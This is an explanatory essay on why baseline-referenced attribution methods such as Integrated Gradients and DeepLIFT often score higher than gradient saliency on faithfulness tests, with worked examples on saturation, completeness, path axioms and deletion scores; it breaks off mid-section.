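# Why Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT Often Score Higher on Faithfulness than Gradient Saliency

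## What the methods compute and how faithfulness is scored

Feature attribution methods explain individual outputs of a neural network. They give each input feature a number, its attribution, meant to measure how much that feature contributed to the output. Some methods, such as gradient saliency, use only the gradient at the input, which measures how the output responds to tiny changes in each feature. Others compare the input with a baseline, a second input chosen by the user, such as a black image. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both use a baseline, and they often score higher than gradient saliency on tests of faithfulness, which check whether attributions reflect what the network computes. Researchers disagree about why, and the disagreement depends on details of the methods and the tests.

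In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave a photograph of several sheep to ResNet50, a standard network for recognising objects, which output the label "cow". The features here are pixels, and the attribution problem is to find which pixels raised the output for "cow". Petsiuk and colleagues masked random parts of the photograph, recorded the output each time, and traced the "cow" output to the one black sheep. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) worked with networks that sort film reviews by sentiment. There the features are words, and "dull" should get a negative attribution if it lowered the output for "favourable". Each word enters the network as a list of numbers called its embedding.

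The network computes an output f(x) for one class from features x₁ to x_N, and the attribution method returns one number per feature.

### Attributions from the gradient

The raw gradient, also known as saliency or vanilla gradient, is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ of the output with respect to each feature, at the actual input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman motivate it in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) with a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, where the size of the weight wᵢ shows how much pixel i matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function (the first-order Taylor expansion) approximates it close to any particular image. The weights of that function are the partial derivatives, and one backward pass computes all of them.

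Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each derivative and, for a colour image, keep the largest value across each pixel's colour channels. A large value means that a small change to the pixel would change the output a lot. Other researchers keep the sign, so a positive number means that raising the pixel's value would raise the output. Ancona and colleagues point out that without the sign, a map cannot separate evidence for the class from evidence against it.

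Gradient × Input multiplies the signed gradient by the feature's value, giving xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Ancona and colleagues illustrate how this differs from the raw gradient with a model of two investments, in which the capital after ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The raw gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. If the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, Gradient × Input gives $105,000 and $10,000, so the first investment accounts for most of the final $115,000. Ancona and colleagues call the raw gradient a local attribution because it describes small changes around the input, and Gradient × Input a global one because it describes the effect of having the feature at all. The products add up exactly to the output in this linear model, but generally not in a deep network.

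Guided Backpropagation changes how the backward pass treats rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are common in image networks and output max(z, 0) for an input z. Backpropagation carries a signal from the network's output back, layer by layer, to the pixels. When a signal g reaches a ReLU, ordinary backpropagation multiplies it by the derivative of max(z, 0), so g passes through if z was positive on the forward pass and becomes zero otherwise. Deconvolution, a visualisation technique that Zeiler and Fergus introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), ignores z and lets g through only if g is positive. Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution is otherwise equivalent to ordinary backpropagation. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) combined the two conditions, so Guided Backpropagation lets g through only if z and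 g are both positive.

| Forward input z | Signal g from above | Backpropagation | Deconvolution | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows how Guided Backpropagation differs from the gradient. Springenberg and colleagues wanted pictures of what excites a neuron, so they discarded negative signals, which belong to units that lower the activation under study. This made the pictures sharper, but they state that the result is no longer a true gradient. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, add that the method can miss features that count against the class.

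### What a baseline is

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of feature contributions that depends on both the input x and a baseline input x′. The paper bases this definition on how people assign blame. Someone who blames ice for a car crash, for example, is comparing the crash with the same drive on a dry road, and without that comparison it is hard to say what the claim means. An image classifier needs a number for every pixel, so the user can't simply leave a pixel out and has to choose values to represent a missing pixel.

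Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline for object recognition, because the network's output for it is close to zero, and an all-zero embedding for text. Shrikumar and colleagues, who call the baseline the reference, also use zeros for handwritten digits, since the background of those images is zero. DNA has no blank letter, so for networks that classify DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues either fill every position with the background frequencies of A, C, G and T, or shuffle the sequence several times and average the attributions over the shuffled copies. They advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list other common baselines, including the average of the data, examples from the training set, and a blurred copy of the image.

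A feature's displacement is the difference between its actual value and its baseline value, xᵢ − xᵢ′. Gradient × Input has an implicit baseline of zero because, as Shrikumar and colleagues observe, multiplying by xᵢ is the same as multiplying by the displacement from zero. The meaning of zero depends on how the engineers prepared the data. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on images centred on zero, so a zero input is the average training image rather than a black one. The raw gradient and Guided Backpropagation have no baseline.

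Integrated Gradients (Sundararajan et al.) averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies each feature's average by that feature's difference from the baseline. DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al.) compares each neuron's activation on the input and on the baseline, and passes the differences back to the features in a single backward pass. Both methods are baseline-referenced: they attribute the difference in model output, f(x) − f(x′), to the features.

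### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. An attribution map can be plausible without being faithful. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They argue that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

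Asking people to rate the maps therefore does not test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg note that if people could tell by looking which features a model had used, they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people do their work does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the sensible-looking maps and rejecting the odd ones, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

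Boxes that people draw around objects have the same weakness. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road under it. A map that marks the road is then correct about the classifier, but the road counts as an error when the map is compared with a box around the car.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can nearly always find some input where the two differ. If researchers label an explanation unfaithful for that reason, they learn little about whether it is good enough to use.

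### Deletion and insertion scores

The usual tests therefore rerun the network on altered inputs instead of relying on human judgment. Zeiler and Fergus used an early version of this idea in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covering parts of an image to find out which parts the classifier needed. If an attribution ranks features correctly, removing the top-ranked features should change the output the most. This reasoning assumes that features contribute independently of one another, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify in much of the literature without endorsing it.

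Petsiuk and colleagues turned the idea into two scores. For the deletion score, the tester removes features one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest, and runs the network after each removal. The tester then plots the output (in their case the probability of the class) against the fraction of features removed and takes the area under the curve. A good ranking makes the output fall early, so a low deletion score is better. For the insertion score, the tester starts from an input with every feature removed, restores the features in the same order, and again takes the area under the curve, but a higher score is better.

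Suppose a linear model f(x) = 2x₁ + 5x₂ + x₃ receives the input (4, 1, 3), so its output is 8 + 5 + 3 = 16. The raw gradient is (2, 5, 1), which ranks x₂ first, then x₁, then x₃. Gradient × Input is (8, 5, 3), which ranks x₁ first, then x₂, then x₃.

To "remove" x₁, the tester has to substitute another number, called the replacement value, just as a baseline needs a number for every pixel. Suppose the replacement value is zero for all three features. Deleting them in the order given by Gradient × Input takes the output from 16 to 8, then to 3, then to 0. With straight lines between the points and the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1, the area under the curve is 6.33. The raw gradient's order gives 16, 11, 3, 0 and an area of 7.33, which is worse. A random ranking, the usual control, would give an average area of 8.

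Now suppose the tester uses the replacement values (3, 0, 2) instead:

| Replacement values | Ranking | Output during deletion | Deletion score | Output during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | Gradient × Input | 16, 8, 3, 0 | 6.33 | 0, 8, 13, 16 | 9.67 |
| (0, 0, 0) | Raw gradient | 16, 11, 3, 0 | 7.33 | 0, 5, 13, 16 | 8.67 |
| (3, 0, 2) | Gradient × Input | 16, 14, 9, 8 | 11.67 | 8, 10, 15, 16 | 12.33 |
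| (3, 0, 2) | Raw gradient | 16, 11, 9, 8 | 10.67 | 8, 13, 15, 16 | 13.33 |

The two methods swap rank even though the model, the input and both sets of attributions stay the same. Removing feature i lowers the output by its weight times (xᵢ − rᵢ), where rᵢ is the replacement value. If rᵢ is zero, that product is Gradient × Input. The replacement values (3, 0, 2) are contrived so that every feature changes by one unit. The drop then equals the weight, so the raw gradient gives the best possible ranking. Areas from different replacement values are not comparable, since the curves end at different outputs. In the lower half of the table, a random ranking would average 12. The replacement value is part of the test, while the baseline is part of the attribution method, and a study may or may not use the same value for both.

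In a linear model, deletion and insertion always agree about which ranking is better if both use the same replacement values. In a deep network they can disagree even then, and Petsiuk and colleagues used different replacement values for each. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant. Blurring small regions did not work because a good classifier can often fill in the missing detail from the surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred copy of the image because, on a blank canvas, the outline of the first restored patch can itself create false evidence. For example, an oval patch may lead the classifier to report a balloon. Sarpong and Commey say the main limitation of both scores is that they depend on such choices.

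Variants of the procedure are common. Ancona and colleagues removed pixels from handwritten digits one at a time, replacing each with zero, and ran the test both from the highest-ranked pixel down and from the lowest-ranked up. For text, researchers measure comprehensiveness, which is how much the output changes without the top-ranked words, and sufficiency, which is how well those words alone preserve it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for networks that analyse tissue images, recommends insertion and deletion, or a test that retrains the network after removal, for checking maps made with Petsiuk and colleagues' masking method. Other tests compare the summed attributions of random groups of features with the effect of removing those groups (Sensitivity-n), or replace the trained weights with random ones to see whether the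 map changes.

There are three competing views on why baseline-referenced methods often score higher. The first is that a baseline repairs a real defect, because the gradient at the input can be zero for a feature that had a large effect. Arguments by Sundararajan and colleagues and by Shrikumar and colleagues support this view. The second builds on the distinction Ancona and colleagues draw between local and global attribution. On this view, removal tests measure the effect of taking a feature away, which baseline-referenced methods estimate and raw gradients do not. Others doubt that there is a general advantage. They argue, for reasons Sarpong and Commey give, that the outcome depends on the baseline, the path from it to the input, and the replacement value a study uses.

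## The case that a baseline repairs the gradient: Integrated Gradients

On the first view, the raw gradient has a defect that comparing the input with a baseline fixes. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) illustrates the defect with a photograph that GoogleNet, an image classifier, labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. The pixels with the largest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. To test whether the network was using those pixels in some way that people can't see, the researchers blacked out parts of those areas and ran it again. The score rose slightly, to 0.9966. They concluded that the network did not need those areas and that the gradient had picked out the wrong pixels.

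### Saturation

If a feature has already had its full effect, tiny changes to it do nothing and its gradient is zero, a condition known as saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues give a minimal example, a network with one feature and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

For x below 1, this simplifies to f(x) = x, which has a slope of 1. From x = 1 upwards, the ReLU outputs 0 and f stays at 1. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and x is the only feature, so x must account for the whole rise. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, and Gradient × Input is also 0 because it multiplies 2 by 0.

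Real networks saturate too. When Sundararajan and colleagues gradually brightened thirty random photographs from black, GoogleNet's output for most of them levelled off once the photographs reached about a fifth of full brightness. They suspect that training causes this, because once a network has learned a feature well, typical inputs lie far from the decision boundary, where the output is flat.

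### Averaging the gradient along a line

In symbols, Integrated Gradients gives feature i the attribution

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves along the straight line from the baseline to the input. If the baseline is black, the points on the line are darker copies of the photograph. The integral is the average gradient over the line, and the factor in front of it is the feature's displacement from its baseline value. In the one-ReLU example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so the average is 1/2. The displacement is 2, so the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

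In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum. Suppose it divides the line from 0 to 2 into four equal segments and takes the gradient at the middle of each. The midpoints are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, and the gradients there are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the displacement of 2 gives 1 again.

The midpoint sum is exact here because the bend at x = 1 falls between two segments. The published procedure takes the gradient at the end of each of m segments:

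IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

With four segments, the points are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The derivative does not exist at the bend, and most software returns 0 there, so only the first point contributes and the attribution is 0.5. With 100 segments, it is 0.98.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Each step takes one gradient computation, which returns the derivatives for all features at once. The method therefore usually takes 20 to 300 times as much computation as the raw gradient, regardless of the number of features. Users can check the approximation without knowing the true integral, because the attributions should add up to f(x) − f(x′). If they don't, more steps are needed.

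In one example from the 2016 paper, a language model was given "the shareholders claimed more" and assigned "than" a probability of 0.53 as the next word. Integrated Gradients gave 0.66 to "more", 0.19 to "claimed", −0.14 to "shareholders" and −0.18 to "the", which add up to that probability. The raw gradient gave "more" only −0.0009, although "than" very often follows "more" in English.

### Completeness and Sensitivity(a)

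The attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. To prove it, let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)), the output at each point of the line. Then g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 equals g(1) − g(0). Integrating the right-hand side term by term turns each term into IGᵢ, so

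Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

The proof is harder to get right for ReLU networks, which have bends where the derivative does not exist. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that f is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase function meets both conditions and climbs from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 1. They proved completeness for functions that are Lipschitz continuous (the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved) and have derivatives at almost every point of the path. Common networks are Lipschitz continuous, but the path can still run along a bend. For f = max(x₁, x₂), every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is on the bend, so Integrated Gradients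 is undefined for that path.

Completeness matters to the first view because it helps Integrated Gradients satisfy an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(a). If the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. In Integrated Gradients, every unchanged feature has zero displacement and therefore zero attribution, so by completeness the changed feature receives the whole difference in output.

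The raw gradient breaks Sensitivity(a) in the one-ReLU example. Guided Backpropagation also gives 0 there, and it can break the axiom even without saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

Between the baseline (3, 0) and the input (3, 1), only x₂ changes, and the output falls from 2 to 1. During the backward pass, a signal of −1 reaches the ReLU on x₂. Guided Backpropagation discards it, so x₂ receives an attribution of 0. The raw gradient and Integrated Gradients both give x₂ −1.

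Someone who prefers raw gradients can accept these calculations. At x = 2 in the one-ReLU network, a small change in x leaves the output at 1, so a derivative of 0 correctly describes small changes. Sensitivity(a) concerns the whole change from the baseline to the input. The example therefore shows a defect in raw gradients only if an attribution is supposed to explain that whole change, as it is under Sundararajan and colleagues' definition.

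### The argument for a straight line

Nothing in the completeness proof depends on the line being straight. A path method integrates the gradient along any chosen path γ from the baseline to the input:

∫₀¹ ∂f(γ(α))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(α) dα

Here γ(α) is the position on the path, and γᵢ′(α) is the rate at which feature i changes there. Different paths can give very different attributions. For f = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the results include these:

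| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Change x₁, then x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Change x₂, then x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Once clockwise around the unit square, then the straight line | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂. If x₁ changes first, x₂ is still 0 and x₁ earns nothing.

Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line in two steps. They first stated that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy four axioms:

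- Completeness.
- Linearity: if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Sensitivity(b), also called dummy: a feature on which the function does not depend receives zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions.

This result comes from a theorem Eric Friedman published in 2004 on cost sharing, the problem of dividing the cost of a joint project among the people whose demands caused it.

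Their second step used symmetry. If swapping two features never changes the function, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, then they play identical roles and should receive equal attributions. In the table, the paths that change one feature at a time fail this requirement. More generally, if the two features have different values at any point on a path, Sundararajan and colleagues can construct a symmetric function for which their attributions differ. They concluded that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

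"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" acknowledges that averages over several paths can also satisfy the axioms. The best-known example is the Shapley value, which switches features one at a time from their baseline to their actual values and averages the results over every possible order. The pixels in a 10,000-pixel image can be switched in 10,000! orders, so the paper describes this method as impractical for deep networks.

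### Corrections to the uniqueness claim

Both steps turned out to have gaps. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that Friedman's theorem does not carry over to neural networks. The theorem assumes that extra demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall when a feature rises, so attributions must sometimes be negative.

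Their counterexample again uses f = x₁x₂, now with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), then to (1, 0). On the first leg x₁ is 0, so x₂ receives 0. On the second leg x₂ is 1, so x₁ receives 1. On the third leg x₂ returns to 0 while x₁ is 1, so x₂ receives −1. The attributions (1, −1) add up to the correct total of 0, and the method satisfies all four axioms, but x₂ receives a negative attribution even though its value is the same in the input and the baseline. Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction, and no average of monotone paths could produce a negative attribution here. Lundstrom and colleagues also note that the step from completeness to Sensitivity(a) fails for non-monotone paths, because unchanged features can then receive non-zero attributions.

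Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no attribution may be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline to their actual values. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the weighted averages of monotone path methods. The result extends to ReLU networks if almost none of the paths run along bends in the function. They left open whether the methods that satisfy the original four axioms are exactly the averages of path methods, monotone or not.

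The second step has a gap because symmetry constrains two features only when they share both a baseline value and an actual value. With a black baseline, for example, the axiom does not constrain how a bright pixel is treated relative to a dim one. Lerma and Lucas constructed a rule that follows the straight line when the axiom applies and a curve in all other cases, and it still preserves symmetry. They called their rule artificial and saw no reason to abandon the straight line for it. But methods in actual use also follow other paths. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) includes a proof that its path, which adapts to the network, preserves symmetry.

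Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, restored uniqueness with different sets of axioms:

| Methods under comparison | Axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies |
|---|---|
| Monotone path methods | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All attribution methods | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
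| All attribution methods | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| All attribution methods, for analytic (very smooth) functions | A rule for dividing products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

Affine scale invariance requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the model is adjusted to match. This requirement closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. If a baseline and input differ in every feature, they can be rescaled to all zeros and all ones, so the path between them must be a rescaled copy of the path from all zeros to all ones. Every feature starts at 0 and ends at 1 on that path, so symmetry applies to every pair of features and forces the path to be straight.

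The other new axioms are more specialised. Proportionality applies to models whose output depends only on the sum of the features, and it requires each attribution to be proportional to the feature's value when the baseline is zero. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one model's slope in feature i never exceeds another model's slope in feature j, then i must not receive more attribution per unit of displacement from the baseline than j. To extend this characterisation to ReLU networks, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn either adapt symmetric monotonicity to functions with bends or add another axiom, non-decreasing positivity.

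These theorems are sound, but they convince only people who accept the axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more natural for sharing costs than for explaining networks. They also doubt that there is a single best attribution method, and suggest that the more distinctive axioms indicate where Integrated Gradients is the right choice.

### Dividing the total among features

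Completeness determines the attribution when there is only one feature, but with many features it fixes only the sum, and the examples above show how widely attributions with the same sum can differ. Sarpong and Commey note that if several features differ from the baseline and the output changes, completeness guarantees only that at least one of them receives a non-zero attribution.

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which this matters. Let f = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0), because x₁ is smaller all along the straight line, while the Shapley value gives (0.5, 0.5). They write that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other." But setting either feature back to 0 takes the output from 1 to 0, and Integrated Gradients gives x₂ no credit for this. That resembles the fault in the gradient shown by the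 one-ReLU example. Sensitivity(a) does not rule it out, because both features differ from the baseline. The raw gradient at the input is also (1, 0), so averaging along the line has made no difference.

An unequal split looks more reasonable for other functions. For f = x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of the output to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂, in proportion to the exponents. The Shapley value gives each feature half, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider this equal split naive given the function's structure. But here too, removing either feature takes the output to zero. The right division depends on what the user wants an attribution to measure.

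Completeness also cannot raise a deletion score by itself. Suppose the Gradient × Input attributions for an image add up to 4, while f(x) − f(x′) is 8. Doubling every attribution gives the sum that completeness requires, but it doesn't change the ranking, and the deletion score depends only on the ranking. If Integrated Gradients scores higher, it must order the features better, for instance by ranking saturated features higher.

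Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, likewise call completeness "necessary but not sufficient". They prove that a short list of axioms determines the attributions for a fixed path, so the choice of path remains open. They learn paths from a model that transforms random noise into realistic images. In the ideal version of their theory, the path is again a straight line, but each input has its own baseline.

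### Why the authors turned to axioms

In the 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues tested their method by blacking out the 5,000 highest-ranked pixels of each image, about a tenth of the total, in steps of 100. Across 150 images, GoogleNet's score fell further when Integrated Gradients ranked the pixels than when the raw gradient did. They also measured how much of each map lay inside hand-drawn boxes around the objects. Integrated Gradients placed a larger share inside the box for 82 of 100 images, and the average difference was 8.4%.

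They doubted both tests. An image with thousands of black pixels looks unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange rather than because the network has lost something it needed. The boxes were doubtful because useful evidence can lie outside the object, a problem Petsiuk and colleagues also raised later. They left both tests out of the 2017 paper, explaining that no test they could think of could separate the effects of altering the data from those of a badly behaved network or attribution method. Axioms at least constrain the attribution method, whatever the network and the data are like.

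If blacking out pixels can mislead, higher deletion scores are weak evidence that the baseline repaired the gradient, and the reflex-camera experiment relied on blacking out pixels too. The 2016 deletion test is further limited because it used black as both the baseline and the replacement value. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the pixel's displacement from black, which is the change the test makes, while the raw gradient does not include this factor. Because the test left out Gradient × Input, it cannot separate the benefit of averaging the gradients from that of multiplying by the displacement.

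## The same case by finite differences: DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT handles saturation by comparing two runs of the network, one on the baseline and one on the input, instead of averaging gradients at many points between them. A neuron whose slope is zero at the input may still have a very different output there than at the baseline, and DeepLIFT passes that difference back to the features.

### Multipliers and their rules

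For each neuron, DeepLIFT subtracts the activation on the baseline from the activation on the input. For a feature this difference, Δx, is the displacement, and for the output it is Δy = f(x) − f(x′). Within each layer, DeepLIFT divides Δy into contributions C(x→y) that add up to Δy, so completeness holds at every layer. The multiplier from x to y is the contribution per unit of difference:

m(x→y) = C(x→y) / Δx

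Shrikumar and colleagues compare this to a derivative taken over a finite change. Like derivatives, multipliers follow a chain rule. If the feature x affects the output y through neurons hⱼ, then

m(x→y) = Σⱼ m(x→hⱼ) × m(hⱼ→y)

DeepLIFT can therefore compute multipliers backwards layer by layer, as in ordinary backpropagation, then multiply each feature's multiplier by its displacement to get its contribution. If the features' contributions to each hⱼ add up to Δhⱼ, and the contributions of the hⱼ to y add up to Δy, then the features' contributions to y also add up to Δy.

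Three rules supply the multipliers for single steps:

- The Linear rule applies to weighted sums, z = c + Σ wᵢxᵢ, and uses the weight wᵢ as the multiplier. The bias c is the same in both runs, so it drops out and never receives a contribution.
- The Rescale rule applies to functions of one input, such as a ReLU, and uses the change in output divided by the change in input. If the change in input is close to zero, it uses the derivative to avoid dividing by a tiny number.
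- The RevealCancel rule replaces Rescale where positive and negative influences on a neuron may cancel.

### Two inputs that saturate together

Consider the network y = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b), with a = b = 1 and a baseline of zero:

| Quantity | On the baseline | On the input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z = 1 − a − b | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h = max(0, z) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
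| y = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier from a to z is −1, from z to h it is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5, and from h to y it is −1. Their product is 0.5, and a differs from its baseline by 1, so a's attribution is 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for b. Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions because the slope in each feature is 1 over the first half of the line from the baseline to the input and 0 over the second half.

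The raw gradient is 0 for both features because z is negative and the ReLU blocks the signal. Gradient × Input and Guided Backpropagation also give 0. Removing one feature gives 0 too, because if a returns to 0, then z = 0 and y is still 1. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore count saturation as a problem both for gradients and for methods that remove features one at a time.

A score of 0 is less clearly wrong here. Either feature alone is enough to produce the full output, so removing one has no effect. The attributions of 0.5 instead split credit for the rise from 0 to 1 between the two features.

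### A small change that moves the attribution by ten

A gradient can also overstate a feature's effect. Take a ReLU with a bias of −10, y = max(0, x − 10), and a baseline of zero:

| x | Output | Gradient × Input | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.01 | 0.01 | 10.01 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 2 | 12 | 2 |

The slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 10, so Gradient × Input jumps from 0 to about 10 while the output barely changes. At x = 10.01, Gradient × Input in effect attributes 10.01 to x and −10 to the bias. DeepLIFT's multiplier there is 0.01/10.01, and multiplying it by the displacement of 10.01 gives 0.01. Integrated Gradients gives the same result because the slope is 1 only over the last 0.01 of the line from the baseline to the input.

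This artefact can change a ranking. If we add a second feature, so that y = max(0, x₁ − 10) + x₂, and the input is (10.01, 5), Gradient × Input attributes 10.01 to x₁ and 5 to x₂. It ranks x₁ first, although setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by only 0.01. DeepLIFT attributes 0.01 to x₁ and 5 to x₂, so it ranks x₂ first. When deleted features are set to zero, the deletion score (lower is better) is 3.75 for Gradient × Input's ranking and 1.26 for DeepLIFT's. Here the baseline improves the ranking as well as making the attributions add up.

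### Saturation at the output

Many classifiers end with a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, or a softmax, which turns a set of class scores into probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a sigmoid applied to x₁ + x₂. With both inputs at their baseline of zero, the output is 0.5. If x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0, the output is almost 1 and x₁ receives an attribution of 0.5. If x₂ also rises to 100, the output hardly changes. By completeness, the two attributions must still sum to 0.5, so x₁ drops to 0.25.

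They avoid this by explaining the logit, the score that enters the sigmoid or softmax. For a softmax, they also subtract each feature's average contribution over all classes, because raising every class score equally doesn't change the probabilities.

Using the logit also helps the raw gradient. In the example, the derivative of the sigmoid's output is almost zero, while the derivative of the logit is 1. This removes some saturation without a baseline, so a fair comparison must apply both methods to the same output.

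### What RevealCancel adds

Rescale fails on min(a, b) in the same way as Integrated Gradients, by crediting the whole output to the smaller feature. A network can compute this function as a − max(0, a − b). With a = 1, b = 3 and a baseline of zero, the ReLU's input changes from 0 to −2 and its output stays at 0. Its multiplier is therefore 0, so b receives nothing and a receives the whole output of 1.

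RevealCancel splits the change in the ReLU's input into a positive part Δz⁺, here +1 from a, and a negative part Δz⁻, here −3 from b. If z′ is the ReLU's input on the baseline and f is the ReLU, the rule credits the positive part with

Δh⁺ = ½[f(z′ + Δz⁺) − f(z′)] + ½[f(z′ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z′ + Δz⁻)]

This averages the effect of adding the positive part before and after the negative one. Swapping the signs gives Δh⁻. In the example,

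Δh⁺ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(0 − 0) = 0.5

Δh⁻ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(0 − 1) = −0.5

The ReLU's output enters the final sum with a minus sign, so a receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and b receives 0.5. The formula averages over the two orders in which the positive and negative parts can be added, so Δh⁺ and Δh⁻ are the Shapley values of those parts.

This does not extend to whole networks. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) shows that both rules compute exact Shapley values for small pieces of a network and then pass them back. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), chaining these pieces gives biased estimates of the network's Shapley values.

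RevealCancel can also amplify noise. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, p − q − 1), the baseline is zero, and the input is p = 3, q = 2.5. The neuron outputs zero for both the baseline and the input, so Rescale assigns zero to both p and q. RevealCancel assigns them +1 and −1, because p alone would have activated the neuron. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer Rescale if activity below the threshold is likely to be noise. Their software came to use Rescale in convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and RevealCancel in fully connected layers, where every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer.

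Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, tested these settings on neurons inside a network that classifies handwritten digits. In each layer they took the 10% of neurons that had moved furthest from the baseline and reset them to their baseline activations. They then compared the change in the output with the sum of the neurons' contributions:

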